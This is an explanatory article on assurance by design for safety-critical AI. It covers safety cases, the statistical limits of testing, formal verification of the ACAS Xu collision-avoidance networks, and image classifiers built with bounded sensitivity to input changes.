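# Assurance by Design for AI: Building Mathematical Guarantees into Models for Safety- and Security-Critical Missions

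## What assurance by design means and why testing alone falls short

Assurance by design is an approach to building AI systems for work in which a single failure could kill people, black out a region or expose a military secret. Engineers who follow it first decide what the system must always or never do. They then choose its structure, training and surroundings so that they can prove those properties, or at least put a mathematical bound on how often the system violates them. Most AI instead comes from empirical development, in which a team trains a system, tests it, fixes the failures it finds and releases it once failures have become rare, without proving that no others remain.

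To see the difference, suppose a neural network flies an unmanned survey aircraft that must never leave a marked block of airspace, because airliners use the sky next to it. One team could fly the network in simulators and over test ranges, retrain it whenever it strays, and stop when it has not strayed for a long time. Another team could add a small conventional program that reads the aircraft's position from an ordinary navigation system and halts the aircraft short of the boundary, whatever the network commands. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a "geofenced" aircraft of this kind as a case in which engineers can assure the whole vehicle without trusting the AI inside it.

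### The terms, applied to the aircraft

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers state the property in a specification, which says precisely and checkably what the system must or must not do. Here, it could require the distance *d* from the aircraft to the fence, counted as negative outside the fence, to stay at or above zero from take-off to landing.

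The operating domain is the range of conditions in which people may use the system and for which its developers make claims, such as daylight flights in winds below 12 metres per second. The environment model is the mathematical description of the world that a guarantee assumes. In an invented example, the model for an aircraft that can brake to a hover consists of four assumptions: its speed never exceeds 20 metres per second, its navigation error never exceeds 5 metres, the guard program reacts within half a second, and full braking slows the aircraft by at least 4 metres per second every second.

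These figures determine how far from the fence the guard must act. During the half-second delay, the aircraft covers at most 10 metres. Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/2*a*, which is 400/8, or 50 metres. With another 5 metres for navigation error, the guard must act as soon as the measured distance to the fence falls to 65 metres.

A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a property once checked, and anyone can check it independently. For the fence, it is the formula *B* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*, which is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop, where *v* is the speed towards the fence. When braking starts, *B* is at least zero. While the aircraft brakes at an actual rate *a*′ no smaller than *a*, *B* changes at the rate *v*(*a*′/*a* − 1), which is never negative. So *B* stays at or above zero until the aircraft halts, and so does *d*. A sceptic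 can confirm this on paper without flying the aircraft or seeing the network.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. A verification method is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. A sound method can still reject good designs. For example, one that assumes the worst wind everywhere may reject a 65-metre margin that would have been enough, and the mission then loses some usable airspace.

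A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. For the aircraft, the top claim would be that its flights do not endanger airliners. The formula, evidence that the guard's code computes it correctly, and test records for the 5-metre and half-second figures would support that claim. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say a safety case should also record doubts about its own argument, as explicit "defeaters" that the team must refute or accept as remaining risk.

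Most of those doubts should be about the physical figures. A broken receiver, or a hostile transmitter that imitates navigation satellites, could shift the reported position by 200 metres and send the aircraft through the fence while the formula remained true. The team therefore still needs tests and failure statistics for the receiver, motor and clock, which engineers know how to measure, but no longer for the network.

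### The specification gap

The specification gap is the difference between what a team specified and proved, and what people need in the real world. For example, an aircraft that never leaves its geofence can still crash into a school inside it. A proof cannot close this gap because it starts from the written specification.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) retells a case that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlling a chemical reactor had an instruction to leave all "controlled variables" unchanged if a fault occurred. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened a valve to add catalyst. The system engineers had used "controlled variables" to mean temperature and pressure, but the programmers had taken it to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting, and the reactor overheated. It would still have been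 possible to prove that the code followed the instruction as the programmers understood it.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. They trace all the failures to the earlier step of setting those requirements. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. If they are right, more proof would strengthen verification, which aviation already does well, but would do little to prevent the requirements errors that lead to fatal accidents. AI systems are in a worse position because their verification is weak too.

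### How much a clean test record supports

Suppose a system has a chance *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that all *n* trials are clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound on *p* at the value where this chance falls to 5%, because a larger *p* would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Three thousand clean flights therefore support a claim, at 95% confidence, of at most one failure per thousand flights.

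Civil aviation rules set a much harder target. Catastrophic failures must be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that, because a modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, the failure rate can be no higher than about one in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a team would need three billion failure-free hours to support that claim, which would take some 340,000 years with one aircraft or 340 years with a thousand, flying day and night.

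Bloomfield and Rushby give about 115,000 years, and the two figures are consistent. They say that *n* hours without failure, without other information, give only even odds of another *n*. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally likely before the test. The chance of *m* further hours without failure is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which equals one half when *m* = *n*. A billion hours without failure would therefore give even odds of another billion, while 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion per hour takes three times as long.

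Repairs make empirical development even harder. Failure-free test hours logged before a repair apply only to the old version of the system, so a strict count restarts from zero. With ordinary software, an engineer may be able to show that a small fix did not affect the rest of the program. Retraining can change weights throughout a neural network, which makes this hard to show.

Testing can be enough when the target is modest, since a few thousand trials can support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand, and many systems need no better. The trials must still be drawn at random from the operational profile, which is the actual mix of conditions in service. Failures must also be identified correctly, and future conditions must resemble past ones. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that the usual benchmarks for AI systems do not meet these requirements. The National Academies' *Machine Learning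 for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how the last requirement fails in medicine, where an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital makes more errors at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or rural patients.

The 3/*n* rule does not bound the failure rate under attack, because it covers only the average over the conditions from which the testers drew, and an attacker does not draw at random. If the aircraft's network misread one camera image in ten billion, no realistic test campaign would find that image. But an attacker who found it and could paint it on a roof would make the network fail on every pass. Researchers have already made small stickers that cause image classifiers to misread traffic signs. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such manipulation, the National Academies put the best accuracy at not much more than 70%.

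### Why high confidence needs a view of the inside

Regulators still certify airliners, and the safety record supports their decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that certifiers first study the design to establish what the hazards are, how each part deals with them, and whether the code does what its specification requires. If this study makes them 95% confident that a control program contains no faults, testing has to address only the remaining 5% of doubt. Under a method called conservative Bayesian inference, *n* hours without failure then make another 10*n* likely. Without the prior study, the same *n* hours would give only even odds of another *n* without failure.

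Certifiers build the remaining confidence in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year of service requires confidence for only 100,000 hours, because few aircraft are flying, and 10,000 test hours without a failure are enough to provide it. Each year's record then supports a claim covering more hours the next year. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts this approach only if the prior confidence is justified, and Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that the earliest users face the greatest risk. The 95% figure is itself a human judgement, so if certifiers have misjudged the design, the calculation based on that figure will also be wrong.

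A neural network gives them little basis for such a judgement. It is a long calculation whose constants, called weights, come from data. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go into the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, here a steering command. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the output with the desired output on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Engineers choose the examples and write the training procedure, but nobody sets the weights by hand, and there may be billions of them.

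In ordinary flight software, an engineer can find the lines of code that turn the aircraft back at a geofence and trace them to a requirement, but a neural network has no such lines. According to the National Academies, data specify what a learned component should do. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible input, so users have to trust that the network behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its examples. Sometimes the network has learned the wrong pattern. One system meant to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

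This undoes the usual order of safety engineering, the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, refining what the whole system must do into requirements for subsystems, then for components, then into code. They then work up the right arm, checking each level against its counterpart on the left. Shaw reports Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the V-model because machine learning is probabilistic and the V-model needs rigour. Probability is perhaps the smaller problem, since many trained networks always give the same output for the same input. The larger one is that the bottom of the V is missing, because there is no written component specification that someone could refine, step by step, into weights. The National Academies keep the V-model but adapt each of its phases to learned components.

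Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that critical claims should depend as little as possible on a system's learned part. In what they call the dependability perspective, engineers surround that part with simpler ones that they can assure by conventional means. In the rival "trustworthiness" perspective, engineers claim assurance for the AI itself, based on careful training, testing and restriction. Bloomfield and Rushby also regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. These proposals aim at quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour.

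They acknowledge a limit to their own approach. The fence guard works because a navigation receiver can locate the aircraft without machine learning. A guard for a self-driving car must locate pedestrians, and without machine learning it can form only a crude picture of the road. If it uses learned perception instead, it shares the weakness it was supposed to protect against. Adding a second, different system helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would together fail once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but no feasible test can establish independence at that level, and a scene that is hard to interpret may cause both to fail.

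### The design sequence, and what missions demand of it

A team that designs for assurance identifies hazards and threats, writes a specification, models the environment, chooses a structure, establishes a proof or bound, adds runtime checks, and renews the evidence after a change. This order is close to the traditional one that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for aircraft. National-security laboratories have published requirements and research plans for such work, which show what the laboratories need but not that anyone has met those needs.

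A hazard is a circumstance that carries an unacceptable risk of harm, and a threat is its counterpart in security. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) sets out a seven-year, $45 million research effort on digital technology in nuclear deterrence, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and critical infrastructure. It covers digital controllers in general, with or without AI, and uses two threat models. The first has no intelligent adversary, and the danger comes from unintended and emergent behaviour. In the second, the adversary has a nation state's resources and at most one insider, which may be a person or a thing such as a corrupted compiler. Under the second model, the designers of the survey aircraft would have to consider whether their own tools could remove the fence check from the guard. No number of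 test flights with an uncorrupted compiler would reveal that possibility.

The next step is specification, which includes defining the range of inputs that the claim covers. GTRI (2024), the applied research arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology, is working with the National Security Agency's Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research on AI for uses in which one error could be catastrophic. Jessica Inman, a researcher at GTRI, says that users of such systems need developers to show mathematically that a model gives the expected outputs within a certain range of input conditions. She wants developers to consider this from the start, rather than adding security to a finished algorithm. GTRI plans to recognise inputs outside the range and pass them to models that suit them better.

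Some requirements have no known mathematical definition. The National Academies observe, for example, that nobody has a formula for "there is a car in this image". Designers who want a proof therefore tend to write requirements about quantities closely tied to the system's actions, such as distance or speed.

The environment model matters most where data are scarce. *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications* (Acquesta, 2024) lists how Sandia's missions differ from industry's: sparse and incomplete data, problems that require extrapolation beyond the data, tight limits on size, weight and power, decisions under time pressure, and possible adversaries. Testing helps little here because the trials are few and come from the wrong conditions. Equations of motion can predict behavior in conditions nobody has recorded, provided the physics still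 holds there. Machine-learning models are hard to verify, according to Acquesta, because verification normally means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and these models "do not start with equations".

When choosing a structure, designers can sometimes change the mission to make it provable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which needs sophisticated learned perception on a public road but only a conventional guard on its own isolated track. This approach requires building the track, and the bus cannot travel anywhere else.

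*Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, compares the tools available for obtaining the proof or bound. Testing and simulation provide no formal guarantee. Formal verification does, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Statistical methods suit uncertain systems but give only probabilistic guarantees. Monitoring during operation has to work without access to the true state of the world. No single tool covers a whole system, so a safety case usually has to combine several and show which tool supports each claim.

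Whether a runtime check can safely stop a system depends on what counts as failure in the mission. The survey aircraft can stop and hover, just as a faulty train can halt on the line. Sandia National Laboratories focus on controllers that fail to function, and for these a guard that shuts everything down would itself cause the failure. Such a system needs a backup that can carry on with the task, which is far harder to build than one that stops. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) asked participants that August which architectures withstand various AI failures. It suggested that formal methods could provide "guaranteed boundaries" on non-deterministic AI. The document contains questions but no findings, which suggests that the matter was still open.

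Evidence of safety also goes out of date. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, treats safety as continual redesign, and the Sandia campaign sets deadlines for it. Its researchers aim to deliver an updated verdict within two weeks of a technical surprise, such as a new threat or a failed test, and to build a controller to altered requirements within six months, with as much assurance as the time allows. They also pursue an entirely secure controller at any cost, though they assume it is impossible. Such deadlines favour structures whose proofs remain valid after retraining. A proof about a network's weights no longer applies once the network is retrained, but the proof of the fence guard holds through any number of retrainings, as long as the guard and its four assumptions stay the same.

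### Where the mathematics can enter

Designers can build a property into the structure of the model. For example, they can limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, or add a final layer that can only produce permitted commands. Such a hard constraint holds for whatever weights training produces, whereas a penalty during training makes violations rarer but still possible. The constraint also limits what the network can express, which may reduce its accuracy.

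Designers can instead train the network freely and prove the property afterwards, using software that analyzes all inputs in a stated region at once. But the proof may fail or never finish. According to the National Academies, one family of these methods, which certifies resistance to small changes in an image, does not scale to large, deep networks. Any proof also holds only for the weights that the software examined.

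Runtime assurance places verified components around an unproved model. A monitor switches control to a backup when the model would leave the safe region. The proof therefore does not depend on the size of the network. However, the monitor must reliably measure how close the danger is, and every false alarm interrupts the mission.

Rules on how data moves instead control what the model's output can reach. Conventional safety engineering has long used partitioning, which separates the critical parts of a system from the rest. On the survey aircraft, such a rule could allow only a file signed by the operator before take-off to set the fence's coordinates, and prevent any text, image or network output from changing them in flight. The rule would hold even if an attacker fully controlled the network, but that attacker could still fly the aircraft into a building inside the fence.

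## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties of a trained network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it takes measurements of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, and outputs an advisory to turn left, turn right or carry on. Researchers compressed an early version into neural networks, which are now among the most popular test cases for formal verification. The networks are small, and because their inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, engineers can write down at least part of what a good advisory would be.

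### From a table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu first built a table that scores each advisory at each point on a grid of possible encounters between two aircraft. They computed the scores by dynamic programming, an optimisation method that works backwards from the outcome of a sequence of decisions. Seven numbers define an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and left or right turns at 1.5 (weak) or 3 (strong) degrees per second. In flight, the computer finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the best score.

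Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table had 120 million grid points and 600 million scores. It took up over 2 gigabytes, even after the designers had thinned out the original by a factor of 180. The table would have to be smaller than about 120 megabytes to fit on older certified avionics computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The team therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores.

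One large network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Only the network for the current combination runs, and it takes the other five numbers as inputs and outputs a score for each advisory. In the version that later researchers verified, each network has six hidden layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. All 45 fit into less than 3 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size.

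A network of this size cannot reproduce every score exactly. Where two advisories have nearly equal scores, a small error can reverse their order. Julian and colleagues penalised such reversals more heavily during training. With this change, their large network reproduced 90–94% of turn advisories, up from 72–74%.

In ten million simulated encounters, the final set of 45 networks had 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 1.472 for the table. This difference is too small to count as a gain in safety. The networks raised alerts in slightly fewer encounters (65% instead of 67%) but reversed the direction of a turn more often (3.1% instead of 2.7%). Simulation was useful during development, when it showed that the first set of small networks had 1.846 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, a quarter more than the table. The team then changed the training until the excess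 disappeared.

One advantage of the table for assurance was that engineers could in principle check all 120 million entries, because its answer depends only on the nearest grid point. But a network's answer can change anywhere between those points. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulating millions of states cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and proposed formal verification to obtain that guarantee.

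### How a verifier works

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have. One requires that the network not output "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft. Under another, the network must output a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Each property has exact ranges. Those for the head-on case include a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and a direction within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.

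A verifier searches these ranges for an input that breaks the property. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the ranges, including the untested ones.

The hidden units in these networks are ReLUs, which take a weighted sum *z* and output max(0, *z*). A unit is active when *z* is positive and passes it on unchanged, and inactive when *z* is negative and outputs zero. For a fixed set of active units, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, which computers can search quickly, but the set of active units changes with the input.

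The verifier therefore begins by bounding each unit. From the ranges of the inputs, it computes the lowest and highest sum that can enter each unit of the first layer, then the range of that unit's output, and so on to the last layer. A unit whose sum is always positive or always negative doesn't need to be split into cases, but the others may.

Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output *y* = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5), and the specification requires *y* ≤ 0.6. The first unit's output is between 0 and 1. The second unit's input is between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output is between 0 and 0.5. From these ranges, the lower bound on *y* is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1, which does not prove that *y* ≤ 0.6.

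The bound is loose because it treats the two units as independent, although both receive the same *x*. The first unit outputs 1 only when *x* = 1, where the second outputs 0.5, not 0. The verifier accounts for this dependence by splitting the range at *x* = 0.5, where the second unit changes state. The first unit needs no split because *x* is never negative.

- For *x* between 0 and 0.5, the second unit is inactive, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 0.5.
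- For *x* between 0.5 and 1, both units are active, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5.

So *y* never exceeds 0.5, and the property holds. The split alone would not have proved this, because interval bounds on the right-hand piece would still allow *y* to reach 1. The proof also needs the linear formula, which makes the two occurrences of *x* cancel. If the specification had required *y* ≤ 0.4, the same analysis would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.45.

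Newer verifiers avoid many splits by bounding units with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. Since max(0, *z*) is never less than *z*, the second unit always outputs at least *x* − 0.5, so *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5 over the whole range without a split. In larger networks the lines also leave some slack, and the verifier splits where there is too much.

### Why the number of cases can explode

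Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *n* units give up to 2ⁿ. If all 300 units of one ACAS Xu network were undecided, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many combinations cannot occur, and a verifier can drop a whole branch as soon as the bounds on it are good enough. But no known method guarantees that the verifier can drop enough branches.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three statements to be true. If true is written as 1 and false as 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *q*₃) equals 1 when at least one of the three statements is true and 0 when none is. The network computes this expression for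 each of the *n* clauses and adds the results, so the sum reaches *n* only if the values satisfy every clause. A few more units force the inputs to lie close to 0 or 1. A method that could always decide quickly whether such a network can output *n* would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Before Reluplex, dedicated verifiers could handle networks with about 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex extended the simplex method, a standard procedure that adjusts variables until they meet a set of linear conditions. It treated each unit's input and output as separate variables that could temporarily violate the max(0, *z*) rule, repaired the violations one by one, and split a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after it had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

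The results below cover all ten properties. Run times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Result | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
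| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
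| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Out of time | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

The failure of property 2 showed that the requirement was badly chosen. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can score "clear of conflict" badly after a turn even if the intruder is far away. The team decided that this behaviour was acceptable. For property 8, the verifier found an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

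Reluplex used ordinary rounded computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It checked the accumulated rounding error regularly, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this did not guarantee soundness, so even a property that Reluplex reported as proved might not hold.

### Correct answers, unsafe flights

Property 3 concerns the network's output at a single moment, and it can be true without keeping the aircraft safely apart. It covers speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the own aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The two start at most 1,800 feet apart and close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. A strong turn moves the own aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If both are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other even when the network gives the right answer, which counts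 as a near mid-air collision.

Safety depends on the earlier advisories and how the aircraft moved in response to them. Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the aircraft together over time. Katz and colleagues left this to future work, and Bak and Tran (2022) carried it out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flew straight at constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the own aircraft followed every advisory exactly and immediately.

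The researchers worked backwards from near collisions. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets, according to position, speeds, heading, previous advisory and whether the height difference was changing. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, kept the ones where the networks would have issued the required advisory, and went back another second. If no states were left, nothing could lead to the near collisions in that set. If they reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range, they had found a complete unsafe encounter.

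Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, to make the number of network runs finite. The search then usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. They replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close.

In one encounter, the own aircraft was so slow that it could not avoid the intruder in time, even though the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range. In another, the own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. Without the system, there would have been no near collision. A third went wrong a few seconds before the end, when the networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At that moment, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the own aircraft, and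 the number that represents it jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. If so, part of the problem is how the designers encoded the input, and a pair of coordinates would not have such a jump.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for a narrower operating domain. With the own aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the method checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no unsafe encounter. At 964 feet per second there was one. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, and the original networks could behave differently between grid points. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a near collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous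 time.

Their result also does not show that the compression caused the danger, because they tested the networks but not the table. The networks learned from the table's scores, so the table may fail in some of the same encounters.

Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, each batch the same size as an earlier evaluation of the networks, and sampled speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating domain. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average, mostly between a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. In the equal-height simulations, no near collision involved an own aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at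 882. These results show that a large test campaign can easily miss known faults, but they do not estimate accident rates, because speeds in real traffic are not uniformly distributed.

Engineers could also install the rounding in the aircraft along with the networks. The combined system would again behave like a large lookup table, and the proof would apply to the system in flight. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly. The method works for networks of any size because it only has to run them. But the number of grid cells multiplies with each additional input, so a method that suits five inputs is unworkable for a camera image with thousands.

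### Verification by 2025

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The seventh edition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers seven tools and 25 benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of networks with properties and time limits.

Three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The competition tests the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools also solved property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the problems it settled in 2017, while the whole 2025 set had a six-hour limit. Part of the gain comes from hardware, but the methods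 have also changed, and the best tools now combine straight-line bounds, computed on graphics processors, with case splitting.

Larger networks remain harder to verify, although size is not the only factor. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 194 problems on networks for databases and video streaming, which have up to 37 million weights but at most 308 inputs. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights and 3,072 inputs, it solved 64.5% of the problems within 100 seconds each, after the benchmark's organisers had removed the easiest ones. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16 with 138 million weights, was in an optional part.

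The competition also shows that a verifier's reported proofs need checking. On the 200 problems for those image classifiers, the tool NNV reported 190 as proved, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29. At least 19 of NNV's reported proofs must therefore be wrong. Its developers had included a method for larger networks that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. The rules required tools to submit counterexamples, which the organisers could test, but did not require them to submit proofs. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Such a proof would be a full certificate, because users would not have to trust the tool that produced it.

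Some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but satisfied it on another, because computers round the result of every addition and different processors may add the same numbers in a different order. In the common 32-bit format, for instance, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within a millionth of violating the property. Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that the choice only swapped fifth and sixth place.

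If a network's two best advisories have almost equal scores, a proof obtained on a server may not hold on the flight computer, because the two can round differently. Engineers can guard against this by proving the slightly stronger property that the right advisory wins by more than the largest possible rounding difference. They would then have to bound that difference for the onboard processor.

Memory is another obstacle for large networks. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, address it with CoVeNN, a tool that verifies a network part by part. CoVeNN proves that the output of one part always stays within a certain set, then assumes only that set when it analyses the next part. Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of set. In the small example above, suppose the first part is the two units and the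 second is the subtraction. Passing on only the units' separate ranges gives the useless upper bound of 1 again, but the proof succeeds if the tool also passes on the bound that the first unit's output never exceeds the second's by more than 0.5. CoVeNN refines its assumptions step by step until they are precise enough. On 7 networks and 140 properties, it verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers.

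All of these networks are far smaller than a large language model with billions of weights. The competition included transformers, the type of network on which language models are built, but those in the vision transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 weights because their designers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow. An image-generation benchmark also included some vision transformers. Its networks had between 500,000 and 68 million weights, but only five inputs. Another benchmark tested whether a small language classifier recognises questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, even when someone rewords them. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, but the classifier had only about 4,000 weights, and its input was a list of 30 numbers that a separate language model had computed from the sentence. The proofs cover the classifier for every list in a given range,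 but not the language model that produces the lists, and a new rewording could produce a list outside that range.

No benchmark in the 2025 competition asked for a proof about a complete large language model. Size is one difficulty. Another is that such a model generates one word or word fragment at a time, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Like property 3 of ACAS Xu, a proof about a single step could hold at every step it covers without establishing where the sequence ends.

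## Image classifiers built with bounded sensitivity to input changes

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of brightness values, scores each possible class, such as "truck" or "bird", and outputs the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the answer wrong, often without a visible difference. Verifiers can search for such inputs after training, but on image networks they often run out of time. Some designers therefore build in a limit on how much the scores can change for a given change to the image, so that they can calculate a guarantee directly from the scores.

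### Where small changes matter

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, calls many of its applications "high regret" because faulty decisions can endanger people or cost a great deal. In *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, Kailkhura, a researcher there, describes his team's attack on video surveillance. The team projected light onto a scene that a camera was sending to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The light made the detector miss a coffee cup or report it as scissors. The team did not need access to the detection system.

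Kailkhura also lists malware detection as a target. Attackers have good reason to look for a small change that makes a malicious program pass as harmless while it still does its damage.

Adversarial changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity. The danger they pose in inspection therefore depends on who controls the objects. A factory that checks its own castings for cracks faces less risk than a customs service that scans containers, because a smuggler can choose how to pack a container.

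### Deriving the guarantee

Researchers usually measure change by Euclidean distance. They scale brightness values to between 0 and 1, subtract one image from the other value by value, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. They measure the distance between two lists of scores the same way.

The Lipschitz constant *L* of a network is the most that its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If *F*(*x*) is the list of scores for image *x*, then ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖ for every pair of images *x* and *x*′.

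Suppose the top score leads the runner-up by *m*, and someone changes the image by a distance *r*. For the answer to change, the top score must fall by some amount *a* and another score rise by some amount *b*, with *a* + *b* at least *m*. The scores then move by at least √(*a*² + *b*²), which is smallest when *a* and *b* both equal *m*/2, giving *m*/√2. Since the scores can move by at most *L* times *r*, the answer cannot change as long as *r* is below *m*/(√2·*L*).

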